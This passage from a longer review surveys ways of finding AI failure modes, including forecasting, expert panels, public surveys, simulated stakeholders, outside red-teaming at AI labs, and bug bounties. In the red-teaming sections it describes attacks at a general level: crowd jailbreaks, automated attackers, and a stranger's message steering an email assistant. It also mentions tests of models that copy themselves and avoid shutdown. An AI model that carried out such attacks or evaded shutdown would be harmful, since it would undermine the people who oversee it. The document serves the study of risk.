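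The organisers left questions about the danger from engineered or natural pathogens out of the main tournament, because the funders worried about spreading hazardous information, and asked them in a separate survey afterwards. A participant who thought engineered viruses were the most likely catastrophe would have had little chance to be scored on that view in the main tournament. Participants also would not have earned points for naming a danger that the organisers had missed.

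Participants did identify some possible failure modes in their five million words of written argument. Hadshar's summary of how they thought AI might cause a catastrophe includes attacks on supply chains, biological and nuclear weapons, and AI systems fighting each other over resources. But the institute set out to score probabilities and persuasion, and it didn't check which of these ideas were new to AI developers.

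In the 2023 follow-up, participants proposed the questions themselves, which made it closer to a search. They looked for events before 2030 that would most change their minds about AI risk. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two sides. Still, a lab could use such a list to decide what to watch for. The sceptics' questions would be especially valuable, because they describe evidence that would worry people who aren't worried now.

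LEAP also sometimes asks open questions. In one survey, its organisers asked experts to describe AI's cognitive limitations in their own words, then turned the most common answers into a question for a later survey. This is a sensible way to write a question that many people can answer, but a poor way to find new failure modes, because it leaves out answers that only one person gives, which are the ones a lab is least likely to have heard.

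The lab with the email assistant could reverse the procedure by having each outsider write a few questions they would want answered before launch, before anyone sees a list. The lab would drop the questions its own staff had already asked and keep the rest, however odd, after checking that someone could eventually settle them. For example, it would drop "Will the assistant leak private mail?" because the security team already has it, but keep "Will a court order someone to hand over the assistant's summaries of messages they had deleted?" Human or AI forecasters could then assign probabilities to the remaining questions.

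## Expert panels, public surveys and scenario exercises on AI risk

Forecasting questions can take years to resolve. An organisation that needs to rank AI risks sooner may ask a panel of experts instead, often by the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Panel members answer the same questionnaire several times without meeting. After each round, the organisers send everyone an anonymised summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and members can then change their answers.

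Suppose 20 people estimate the chance that the email assistant will help a thief redirect an invoice payment in its first year. Nineteen say about 2 percent. The twentieth, a fraud investigator, says 30 percent, because thieves already wait inside hacked accounts for a large invoice, and the assistant would tell them when one arrives. In a meeting, she might give way to a senior engineer. In a Delphi panel, the others read her reason without knowing who wrote it, and some may raise their estimates. But she also sees that the other 19 disagree, and may lower her estimate just because she is alone. If the estimates end up closer together, the organisers can't easily tell whether she persuaded the others or gave way to the majority.

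### 272 experts rate 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Of these, 214 completed every round. The researchers supplied the 24 risks the experts were asked about, drawing them from a classification that combines 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks.

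Experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once on the assumption that nobody took extra measures against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and organisations took pragmatic, cost-effective ones. These five risks ranked highest without extra measures:

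| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-copying | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

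The averages are too close for their order to mean much, and different expectations can produce the same average. An expert who is sure that a harm will reach level 3 gives it an average severity of 3, and so does one who thinks it equally likely to be negligible or catastrophic. Dangerous capabilities and competition have the same average severity, but the panel thought dangerous capabilities were more likely to end in catastrophe.

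The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe without extra measures, and five of them more than 10 percent even with such measures. Combining these figures as if the risks were unrelated could greatly overstate the overall chance of catastrophe. If the risks were unrelated, the chance of at least one catastrophe among the 18 would be at least 85 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If the same events would cause several of them at once, the chance could be far lower, though not below the 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities alone. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the panel about the combined chance, and they warn readers not to infer it.

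The ranking also depended on the question. Relying too much on AI ranked 20th by severity but eighth when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list. This may be partly because only people who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

The panel's members came from a narrow range of regions and employers. Of those who gave a region, 79 percent were from North America or Europe, while three people were from Latin America and the Caribbean and two were from Africa. Of those who named an employer, 69 percent worked at universities or other research organisations. Nine people, or 4 percent, worked at frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models.

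Nearly everyone on the panel was therefore an outsider to the leading labs, but the study can't show what difference this made. About 120 people claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities. If lab staff were as common in this group as on the whole panel, it included about five of them, too few to compare with the rest. The panel may also have been unusually worried. People could join by filling in a public form, among other ways, and Saeri and colleagues warn that those who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more concerned than other experts.

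A bigger problem for a lab that wants to find new failure modes is that nobody could add to the list of 24 risks. An email assistant that leaks a message to a stranger and one that reads a summary aloud in front of a violent partner would both come under "loss of privacy". The experts may have described more specific dangers in their written reasons, but the researchers collected those reasons to explain the ratings.

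### What the public adds

The panel judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks. *Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) asked members of the public to name the harms themselves. It surveyed 295 Americans online, recruiting equal numbers from five ethnic categories and two age groups. Participants read about an AI system that can write, draw and hold a conversation, and about a much more capable version five to ten years later. They listed tasks for both and picked the one that AI would change most. They then wrote down who would benefit, and what harm could come from misuse and from the system working badly. Finally, they considered what would happen if nobody developed AI for that task.

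About 35 percent of participants expected misuse to cause social or psychological harm, such as manipulation or misinformation. Thirty-four percent expected the system to cause economic harm if it worked badly, and 30 percent expected physical harm. Mun and colleagues compared these answers with one list of harms that experts had published in 2023. Participants raised some harms that the list omitted or covered in less detail, including distrust of AI, distrust of institutions and stalled progress. They rarely mentioned AI's environmental cost or the treatment of the workers who label its data, both of which the experts had listed.

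These lay people did name harms that a group of experts had not, although a different expert list might have included them. For example, the classification that Saeri and colleagues used mentions mistrust caused by AI decisions that nobody can explain. The analysis may also have hidden the most unusual answers, because three researchers drew up the categories from 80 people's responses and GPT-4 then sorted the rest. A harm that only one of the remaining 215 people thought of had no category of its own.

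A risk workshop could borrow the question about not developing the technology. About 26 percent said that people would depend less on technology, and 13 percent said that people would have more contact with one another or rely on one another more. One participant wrote that without AI to buy their groceries, people would have to "go outside and interact in society". A lab could ask its users what they would miss if they read summaries instead of their own email. One user might say that she can tell from her mother's messages when her mother is getting confused, and that a tidy summary would hide this.

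Other researchers have given the public a fixed list of risks, which shows how people weigh known harms but doesn't let them name others. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 US voters and 120 AI experts to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 risks. Voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than experts did, but the two groups' ratings followed a similar pattern across the risks. Voters did give relatively more weight to misuse, such as terrorists using AI weapons. The experts may not be typical of their field, since fewer than 2 percent of the 8,000 conference authors the researchers emailed took part.

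In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic experts about 71 statements on what AI might do in the next ten years. The public thought these developments less likely on average than the experts did, the apparent opposite of what Gruetzemacher and colleagues found. The choice of statements probably explains much of the difference, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed only risks, while this list included hopeful statements such as "AI creates many jobs". The public still thought it more likely than the experts did that AI would destroy humanity, make people lonely or escape human control. Experts thought it more likely that AI would improve health, but also that it would favour certain groups of people.

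Brauner and colleagues also estimated how much perceived risks and benefits affected people's overall opinion of AI. Benefits counted about three times as much as risks for the experts, and about twice as much for the public. If a lab's staff think like these experts, they may know about a failure mode and still underestimate how much it will bother users. A public survey could correct that underestimate even if it identified no new failure modes.

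Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, asked lay people how to prevent ten harms that AI might cause in the news media. The researchers chose the harms and illustrated them with short stories written by GPT-4 and set five years in the future. Participants named people or organisations that could prevent each harm, and what they should do. This produced 228 proposals after the researchers merged similar ones, and a second group of lay people rated them. The instructions told participants to think only about the harm in question, so the study collected responses to harms the researchers already knew about. The researchers also removed proposals that could not become policy, such as families stepping in when a relative is addicted to AI content, though a company might have found some of those useful.

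### Can AI models stand in for the public?

Finding parents, pharmacists and policy makers for a workshop takes time, so Zhou and colleagues had language models play them. Their program starts with a few roles, such as developer and user. It asks a model in each role who else the product affects, and adds those people as new roles. It then links the roles in a network, and the model in each role builds on risks from the roles linked to it. In the version that worked best, most links connected similar roles and a few connected separate clusters. One ranking method favours risks from roles that connect different groups, such as a clinical pharmacist who links medicine with the people using a chatbot.

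For an AI companion chatbot, risks from this network scored 3.48 out of 5 for novelty. That was about 1.1 points higher than risks listed by a single model, and 0.5 higher than risks from models that played stakeholders without a network.

However, the scoring gave the models no credit for risks that the practitioners had not thought of. In earlier workshops, 45 AI practitioners had named 244 risks for the same kind of chatbot, and five outside experts had rated how creative and non-obvious each one was. Zhou and colleagues matched 108 of these to risks the models had named, and used only those 108 in the comparison. A model could therefore score well by repeating a practitioner's most original idea. The models also seem to have missed the other 136 risks, more than half of what the practitioners came up with.

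In the test with 11 teams of young chatbot users, the models' list seemed to help people think of more risks. Teams that started from it named an average of 5.6 social, economic or environmental risks, compared with 2.4 for teams that started from the practitioners' list. The teams using the models' list named slightly fewer privacy and security risks, averaging 1.0 compared with 1.5.

None of this shows that a simulated parent worries about the same things as real parents, because the researchers never compared the two. Zhou and colleagues warn that simulated people may be caricatures, especially of marginalised groups, and can't fully capture lived experience. They recommend the program only as preparation for a workshop with real people, and write that companies must not give auditors or regulators its output as a substitute for real testimony. That seems right, because although a model's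 output might well include the risk that a violent partner could overhear the email assistant, since people have written a lot about domestic abuse, only someone who has lived with such a partner can tell the lab which settings he checked and what she did to hide her messages. The simulation could still help the lab realise that it should invite someone like her.

### Why agreement is easier to measure than validity

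Most of these studies compare opinions with other opinions. Saeri and colleagues, for instance, tested for consensus about who is vulnerable to a risk and who is responsible for it. They required at least 90 percent of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60 percent to match it. Researchers can apply such a test as soon as they have all the answers. They can also quickly count the risks a group named or ask judges how original those risks seem.

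Checking whether a group was right takes much longer. For the panel's ratings, researchers would have to wait until 2030 and then decide what had happened. They could count deaths, but the panel's definition of catastrophe also includes "authoritarian lock-in", and people could disagree about whether a country had reached that point. Some of the German statements, such as "AI acts according to moral concepts", may never have an agreed answer. Agreement within a group is a poor substitute for checking. For example, nearly all the forecasters wrongly expected AI to miss gold at the Mathematical Olympiad.

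### Checking warnings from 2018

Enough time has passed to check one older exercise against later events. In February 2017, experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism met at the University of Oxford to discuss how people might misuse AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) presented the conclusions a year later, after further research. It covered technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years. *How to respond to the potential malicious uses of artificial intelligence?* (2019), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre involved in the report, also describes it as covering misuse "over the next five years", so February 2023 is a reasonable date for judging it.

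The warning that criminals would impersonate people with synthetic speech came true quickly. In 2019 the head of a British energy company sent about €220,000 to fraudsters after a phone call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company. The company's insurer said the thieves had used AI to imitate the voice. Faked political videos also appeared eventually. The best-known one, from March 2022, appeared to show Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender, but it was crude, he quickly denied it, and it had little effect.

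The report also warned about governments using AI to analyse data on whole populations. The warning was correct, but it was barely a prediction, because police in the Chinese region of Xinjiang were already using such a system to pick out people for investigation.

Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make spear phishing (scam messages tailored to each victim) cheap and to automate hacking, and both warnings came true later than they expected. By early 2023 there was little public evidence of either on a large scale. In a 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues, 54 percent of people clicked a link in emails that AI had researched and written on its own, the same share as for emails by human experts. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model for most of the work in a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations. The warnings would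 score worse in a forecasting tournament because of the delay, but a security team that had started preparing in 2018 would probably have benefited from the extra time.

The report also warned of attacks with swarms of thousands of tiny drones and attacks that make self-driving vehicles crash, but there was no publicly known case of either by 2023. Security researchers did show in 2019 that stickers on a road could steer a Tesla into the wrong lane, so the second kind of attack was plausible.

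These verdicts can't be combined into a score because the report gave no probabilities for its warnings. Brundage and colleagues also described attacks to expect "if adequate defenses are not developed", so an attack that never happened doesn't prove them wrong.

The broader a warning is, the more easily someone can say later that it came true, and the less it helps an engineer decide what to fix. The report said that attackers would exploit weaknesses in AI systems, for example by altering an image so that a model misreads it, or by tampering with its training data. That warning arguably covers a stranger's message that steers an email assistant, since this is the same general kind of attack. But the message works because the assistant follows written instructions, which few systems could do in 2018.

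The clearest omission from the report's summary of threats, which gives about a dozen examples of misuse, is fake sexual imagery of real people. Reddit users had been posting such videos since late 2017, and in 2019 the company Deeptrace found that 96 percent of the deepfake videos it counted online were pornography made without the subject's consent. The choice of participants may have contributed to the omission, since the fields represented at the workshop were mostly technical or military, and none involved working with victims of harassment. In the report, Brundage and colleagues recommended bringing a wider range of people into these discussions.

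"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) deliberately left out some other dangers, including mass unemployment and competition that leads developers to neglect safety. Nearly eight years later, experts in a Delphi study rated competition among the highest risks.

The report also cannot show whether outsiders foresaw more than insiders, because its 26 authors published their warnings jointly. Three of them worked at OpenAI, and most of the others worked at universities or research institutes.

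### Scenario games

In a scenario game, people make decisions inside an imagined future instead of rating or describing it. Shahar Avin, one of the 2018 report's lead authors, later helped develop Intelligence Rising, in which players act as the leaders of governments and AI companies. In 2024, Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher, Alexander Saeri and James Fox published lessons from 43 games played over four years. They described how races between AI developers destabilised the game world and how international agreements between players came under strain.

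The lessons come from the facilitators' experience of running the games and can show which problems came up repeatedly. But players were also responding to rules and events that the designers had written, so a race in the game is weak evidence that one will happen in the real world. The account also doesn't measure whether players came away aware of failure modes they had not already thought of.

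An AI lab could measure that with a blind comparison like the one in the email assistant workshop. Half of its staff, chosen at random, would play the game with outsiders and the other half with colleagues. Judges would then count the valid failure modes that each half added to lists written beforehand. If staff also gave each addition a probability and a date, the lab could later check who had been right.

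## Outside experts invited to red-team a model

Red-teamers use the system they are warning about, unlike most people who answer surveys or play scenario games. If a red-teamer reports that an email assistant forwards private messages to strangers, an engineer can repeat the conversation to check. Majumdar and colleagues trace the name to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. OpenAI has invited outsiders to red-team its models since 2022, when it was preparing to launch its image generator DALL-E 2.

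### OpenAI's four steps

Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI runs a red-teaming campaign. The company first chooses testers based on a threat model, which is a description of who or what might cause harm, how, and to whom. For GPT-4, it prioritized science, cybersecurity, and the chance that the model would act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it wanted people who knew about misinformation and biased images. For o1, scientists judged how well the model could plan biology experiments.

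The threat model therefore limits whom the lab invites. If the email assistant's threat model includes a thief inside a hacked account, the lab will think of inviting a fraud investigator. It will invite someone who works with victims of domestic violence only if an employee has already thought of violent partners. Ahmad and colleagues write that outsiders can widen the areas of testing once they start, but they will add a missing area only if the lab has invited someone who would think of it.

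Next, OpenAI decides which version of the system the testers will use. Each has drawbacks:

| Version | What testers can learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | What the model can do at its worst | Later changes may make the findings obsolete |
| Model with some safeguards | Whether it refuses harmful requests | It is less safe than the final product |
| Model with all planned safeguards | What the whole system still lets through | It may lack the monitoring that comes with launch |
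| Released product | What users really experience | Users have already met the failures |

The version of a model that outside experts test affects how many failures they find and how many of those are new to the lab. Someone who tests an early email assistant may report dozens of cases in which it obeys a stranger's instructions, but the staff already know it does this because they haven't built the filter yet.

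The third step is to give testers an interface, instructions and a way to report what they find. A programming interface lets a tester send thousands of messages automatically, while the ordinary product shows what a user would see. A special feedback tool can show several answers side by side, but it may steer testers into narrow tasks. Testers usually record the conversation, the type of problem, how serious they think it is and why.

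Finally, staff check whether each example the testers found breaks an existing policy. If no policy covers it, they decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. They also turn the findings into tests they can repeat. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more requests like the ones testers had used. Another GPT-4 program then checked whether the system refused or safely rewrote them.

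This last step can make a short visit from an outsider much more valuable. A fraud investigator might write 20 messages in an afternoon, and the lab could generate 2,000 variations and run them on every later version of the assistant. But these would all be based on failures she had already found, so they would mainly help the lab keep old problems from coming back.

### Three findings, and what staff already knew

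Outsiders' findings have changed OpenAI's products. Red-teamers found a category of requests that got past DALL-E 2's defences against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before launch. Testing of GPT-4o's spoken conversation revealed that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI used recordings from the testing to develop safeguards and tests that detect when the model departs from its approved voice. Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 exposed gaps in how the system handled sexual images, self-harm and pictures likely to mislead people, and OpenAI built automated tests for some of these areas.

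These are good examples of uptake, but Ahmad and colleagues don't report what the staff had already found in any of the three cases. For DALL-E 2, there is some indirect evidence that the staff had missed the problem. The requests got past a defence that OpenAI had built against exactly this kind of image, so its builders probably didn't know about them, though they may have known and not yet had time to fix the problem. There is no such evidence for GPT-4o, and engineers who had been talking to the model for months could easily have heard it reply in their own voices. With DALL-E 3, OpenAI had known about the danger of sexual images since at least the previous version, so only the particular gaps could have been new.

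### Anthropic's crowd of 324

In an early Anthropic study, staff found failures that outsiders had missed. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 people in the United States, mostly through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. In each task, a worker held five conversations, usually on different topics, and tried to make an AI assistant behave badly. Workers didn't know which of several models they were talking to. They saw two possible replies at every turn and picked the more harmful one. They made 38,961 attacks and considered about 35 percent successful.

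About 50 of the workers made roughly 80 percent of the attacks, or about 620 each, compared with about 28 each for everyone else. On Mechanical Turk, Anthropic paid $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some workers repeatedly changed only a word or two in the same request. A lab that measures a red team by its number of attacks may therefore count the same idea hundreds of times.

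The study can't show whether people with different backgrounds found different harms, because Anthropic collected the attacks anonymously and the researchers couldn't connect them to the workers' backgrounds. Of the 115 workers who completed a survey, 82 percent were white and about two thirds had a college degree.

Anthropic's own staff also tested the models informally and found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the crowd's data. The researchers saw no attempts by the crowd to get harmful code out of the models, another large gap given that the models had learned from computer code. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that a crowd with more domain experts might have tried this.

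The comparison was unfair because the staff knew how the models worked and nobody gave the two groups the same hours or instructions. Nobody counted how many of the crowd's findings were new to the staff, either. Still, the comparison is direct evidence that outsiders can miss failures that insiders find, and OpenAI's three cases contain no equally direct evidence that insiders can miss failures that outsiders find.

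Crowd workers may also not be able to tell whether an attack has worked. If a model gives instructions for making a weapon, only someone who knows the subject can say whether they are dangerous or nonsense. Ahmad and colleagues expect this problem to grow as models become more capable. This is a good reason to pay for specialists even if they don't think of any new attacks.

People disagreed about simpler cases too. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and rated how successful the attacker had been. Agreement between the reviewers and the attackers was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. The number of failures in a red-team report therefore depends partly on who judges them.

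### Matching testers to the people at risk

Google DeepMind tested whether it matters who attacks a model and who judges the results. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had 225 people hold 8,360 conversations with a model. Testers followed instructions that a program wrote for each conversation by filling in blanks. The instructions gave a rule to get the model to break, how hard to push, and a type of use to imitate, such as looking something up. The tester chose a topic. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the program also named a group to target, such as Black women.

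Assigning instructions to testers stops them from all choosing the same few subjects. It also gives researchers enough conversations about each group to compare the groups. The model was no more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about one race or one gender than another, but it was more likely to do so about some combinations of race and gender, particularly some groups of women of colour. Testers who chose their own targets might never have produced enough examples to show this.

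Members of the targeted group made half of the attacks, and other people made the rest. Two people then rated each conversation and explained their ratings. If the two ratings were far apart, a third person read both explanations and gave a verdict. The raters normally belonged to the targeted group, but the researchers also collected ratings from people who did not.

| | Members of the group | Other people | Statistically significant? |
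|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | No |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | No |
| Ratings that found hate speech | 50% | 41% | Yes |
| Ratings that found stereotypes | 44% | 41% | No |

Members found a violation in 45 percent of cases when the two kinds of harm were combined. For other people, the paper's text gives 30 percent, but its tables give 38 or 39. The 30 percent figure must be a mistake, since other people's rates for each kind of harm were around 41 percent.

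Belonging to the group changed what people recognised as hate speech but made no clear difference to how often they could provoke a violation. Members more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, while other raters seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark. A lab that uses only one kind of rater will probably miss some of these cases.

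However, the instructions already named the harm and the group, so the attackers didn't have to think of either. The experiment can't show whether group members would be better at thinking of a harm nobody had listed.

A Korean study, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), came closer to addressing that question. The researchers recruited 20 people who had faced prejudice because they attended universities outside Seoul. Participants used that experience to work out where a model was likely to be biased. Labs hope to get this kind of knowledge from outsiders, but the researchers describe no comparison group of people who had attended prestigious universities, so we can't tell how much the experience added.

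The work was also hard on participants, who reported stress and negative thoughts about their own group, although they also felt more capable of changing things. The researchers had screened applicants for signs of trauma and excluded seven. A lab should take at least the same care if it asks a woman to attack the email assistant as her violent former husband would. Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent.

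### What testers never try

The instructions a lab gives red-teamers can affect the results almost as much as its choice of model. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from a single line to several hundred words. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions that named different harms in more or less detail. An AI attacker followed each version against five models, for a total of 22,500 attacks.

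A typical change in the kind of harm named in testers' instructions multiplied the odds of a successful attack by 1.24, and a typical change of model multiplied them by 1.31. If 17 percent of attacks initially succeed, the first change would raise that to about 20 percent and the second to about 21 percent. Two labs could therefore report different success rates for the same model because they asked testers to look for different kinds of harm.

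Attacks succeeded 22 percent of the time when the instructions included examples and 14 percent of the time when they didn't. But whether the instructions included examples depended on which of the five original texts the researchers had started from, so something else in those texts may explain the difference. Nobody knows whether people would respond to the instructions as the AI attacker did, and Feffer and colleagues call for studies with human testers.

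Bengio and colleagues add that results can depend on who is on the team and that a red team may miss whole classes of risk, which is one reason a clean result is weak reassurance. For example, Ganguli and colleagues' data contained no successful attacks involving code, but only because nobody had tried any.

Even testers who look in the right place can miss a rare failure. Suppose the email assistant sends a private message to the wrong person once in every 10,000 tasks. A red team that tries 1,000 tasks has a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. If users then give the assistant a million tasks a day, the mistake will happen about 100 times a day.

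A test that finds no failures can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 tasks without a failure, the lab can therefore be fairly confident only that the rate is below 0.3 percent. At a million tasks a day, that would still allow up to 3,000 failures a day. The limit applies only to tasks like the ones in the test.

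Red-team conversations can be very unlike the ones in which real users run into trouble. Weidinger and colleagues compared three sets of red-team conversations (their own STAR data, the Anthropic crowd's attacks and those from a public hacking event) with 3,165 conversations that users had flagged because a model behaved badly. About 30 percent of the flagged conversations were grouped under advice and recommendations, compared with less than 2 percent of each red-team set. Another 13 percent were grouped under images or software, a group with no STAR conversations.

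Some of this difference has harmless explanations, since users may flag an answer because it is useless, and STAR's testers couldn't upload files. But the difference also suggests that a lab should ask some outsiders to use the email assistant for their ordinary correspondence, without trying to break anything. A tester who has been told to attack may never ask it to tidy up a month of old messages, the kind of request that led to Summer Yue losing hers.

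### People and automated attackers

Labs can also use AI systems to attack a model. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), automated attackers produce far more attacks than people can, but they tend to repeat strategies that already work or come up with new ones that fail. OpenAI tried to correct this by training an attacker with rewards both for succeeding and for trying attacks unlike its earlier ones. It also had a model suggest harms to look for, which red teams usually leave to people.

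In at least one comparison on the same models, human testers got past defences far more often than a whole set of automated attacks combined. This account is second-hand, from a review quoted in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), a paper about reviewing research. The human lead may have shrunk as models have improved. When Feffer and colleagues replaced their small attacking model with a leading one, its attacks succeeded more often. The comparison also measured how often attackers could produce harms that the researchers had chosen, so it doesn't show whether people or automated attackers would think of more new ones.

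Current practice combines the two, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). None of these studies compared specialists, crowd workers and automated attackers using the same model, time and instructions. A lab that runs such a comparison should also measure the time needed to check the results, because an automated attacker that reports 10,000 possible failures may keep engineers busy for weeks.

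### Is it a performance?

Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, argue that presenting red teaming as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater", measures that make people feel safe without making them much safer. They add that companies may well use it effectively in private, so their complaint is mainly about what companies and regulators publicly claim red teaming can do, which nobody can easily check.

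For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-team AI systems or do closely related work. Testing usually started after developers had finished building the system, when a serious finding could delay the launch. One tester said his boss hinted on the fifth day of an exercise that the defenders should win. Another said angry leaders ordered his team to stop after it interfered with a weather prediction system.

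Both men worked for outside firms that companies hire to test their AI systems, so they still had bosses and clients to please. A third outsider, a risk expert helping to test a government chatbot, received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 banned terms and tried to make the chatbot repeat them, which gave him little chance to discover a new kind of failure.

In the interviews, one researcher said that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to follow the developers' way of thinking and become less creative, which is a reason to bring in outsiders. Outside experts have blind spots too. Psychologists who advised on a therapy chatbot recommended questionnaires that work well in a clinic. But users found them confusing or lost patience when a chatbot asked the questions, so the company needed to hear from users as well.

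Seventeen interviews are too few to tell us how common such pressure is, especially since more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience, but they show how a company can hire outsiders and still avoid learning much from them.

Defenders of red teaming reply that it finds real problems. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) presents case studies from Microsoft's work on more than 100 of its products, and the Singapore Consensus calls the method "empirically effective at identifying vulnerabilities". This is good evidence that red teams find problems, but weaker evidence for bringing in outsiders, because Microsoft's examples come from its own red team. It also doesn't address the worry that a company will ignore a finding that threatens its launch date. OpenAI's decision to strengthen DALL-E 2 before releasing it is better evidence on that point.

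Majumdar and colleagues accept much of the criticism but want companies to do more red teaming and to start it earlier. In their view, testing a finished model misses the original purpose, which was to challenge a plan while people could still change it. They want a red team to ask at the start whether a product needs AI and what it must never be allowed to do. Outsiders who first test the email assistant a week before launch can report that it deletes the wrong messages, but if the lab had invited them during planning, they could have asked why it needed permission to delete anything.

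## Open calls: bug bounties and public red-teaming events

A lab that invites red-teamers has to guess whose knowledge it will need. In an open call, the lab names a target and lets people decide whether they can find something wrong with it. Bug bounties, in which a company pays anyone who reports a security flaw in its software, have the longest record. Netscape started one in 1995, and the Pentagon announced one in March 2016.

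A bounty payment is also fairly good evidence that an outsider found something valid and new to the company, which is information that most red-team reports leave out. Companies normally pay only the first person who reports a bug, and they generally don't pay for bugs their staff have already logged. A payment doesn't show that the company's own testers would have missed the bug if the company had spent the same money on more of their time.

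### Many hunters, a few bugs each

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) analysed the rewards from 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a website that runs bounties for other organisations. The number of bugs found grew roughly as the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers tended to find about 2.14 times as many bugs.

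A company that doubles its crowd may not see this result. Popular, well-paid programmes attract more researchers, but they may also have more software to search. The data also came from rewards, so the researcher count seems to include only people who found at least one bug. If so, a programme can never have fewer bugs than researchers, which makes an exponent near 1 less impressive.

Most researchers found only a few bugs in any one programme. Even the most productive seemed to reach a ceiling, given as about 40 bugs in the paper's text but about 400 in a caption. A researcher's chance of finding each further bug fell faster than the rewards rose. Maillart and colleagues estimated that the expected payoff from a tenth bug in the same programme was about a third of that from the first, but about one and a half times as much for someone who moved between programmes.

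They explain this with a theory from software testing. Each researcher uses a piece of software slightly differently and so exposes different bugs. Once she has found the bugs her skills and habits expose, she can't easily acquire new habits, but a newcomer brings different ones. Suppose one hunter finds eight bugs in the email assistant in her first month, then four, two and one in the next three months. By the fourth month, a newcomer who would find three in his first month is worth more to the lab, even though he is the weaker hunter.

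Maillart and colleagues therefore advise companies to focus on recruiting new participants rather than keeping successful ones. They think Uber's plan to hire a group of experts from its bounty programme could backfire, because people who don't expect a job offer may stop taking part. But they had no data on hours worked, so they couldn't tell a hunter who had run out of ideas from one who had left for a newer programme with easier bugs. They did find that new programmes drew reports away from existing ones. If money is the reason people leave, higher rewards might bring the old hunters back.

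In 2018 Daniel Votipka and colleagues interviewed 25 people, some of them outside hackers and others companies' own software testers, to compare the two groups. Both described searching in much the same way, but their results differed, mainly because hackers had seen many kinds of software and flaws while testers knew their own company's product. This suggests that a company could get part of what hackers offer by giving its testers more varied experience. However, the researchers relied on participants' own accounts and didn't compare how many flaws each group found in the same software.

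### Can a random group beat the best?

The advice to keep bringing in new people fits a famous claim by Hong and Page (2004). In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, they argue that a team of 20 picked at random from 1,000 applicants can do better on a hard problem than the 20 who scored highest on a test. The top scorers tend to think alike, so they get stuck in the same places.

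Their main evidence is a computer simulation in which solvers search for high values among 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver can check only three fixed distances ahead, such as one, four and 11 steps. It moves whenever it finds a higher value and stops when none of the three checks finds one. In a group, the next solver starts where the last one stopped, and the search ends when no solver can improve on the result. Over 50 trials, groups of the ten best solvers reached an average value of 92.56, and groups of ten random solvers reached 94.53.

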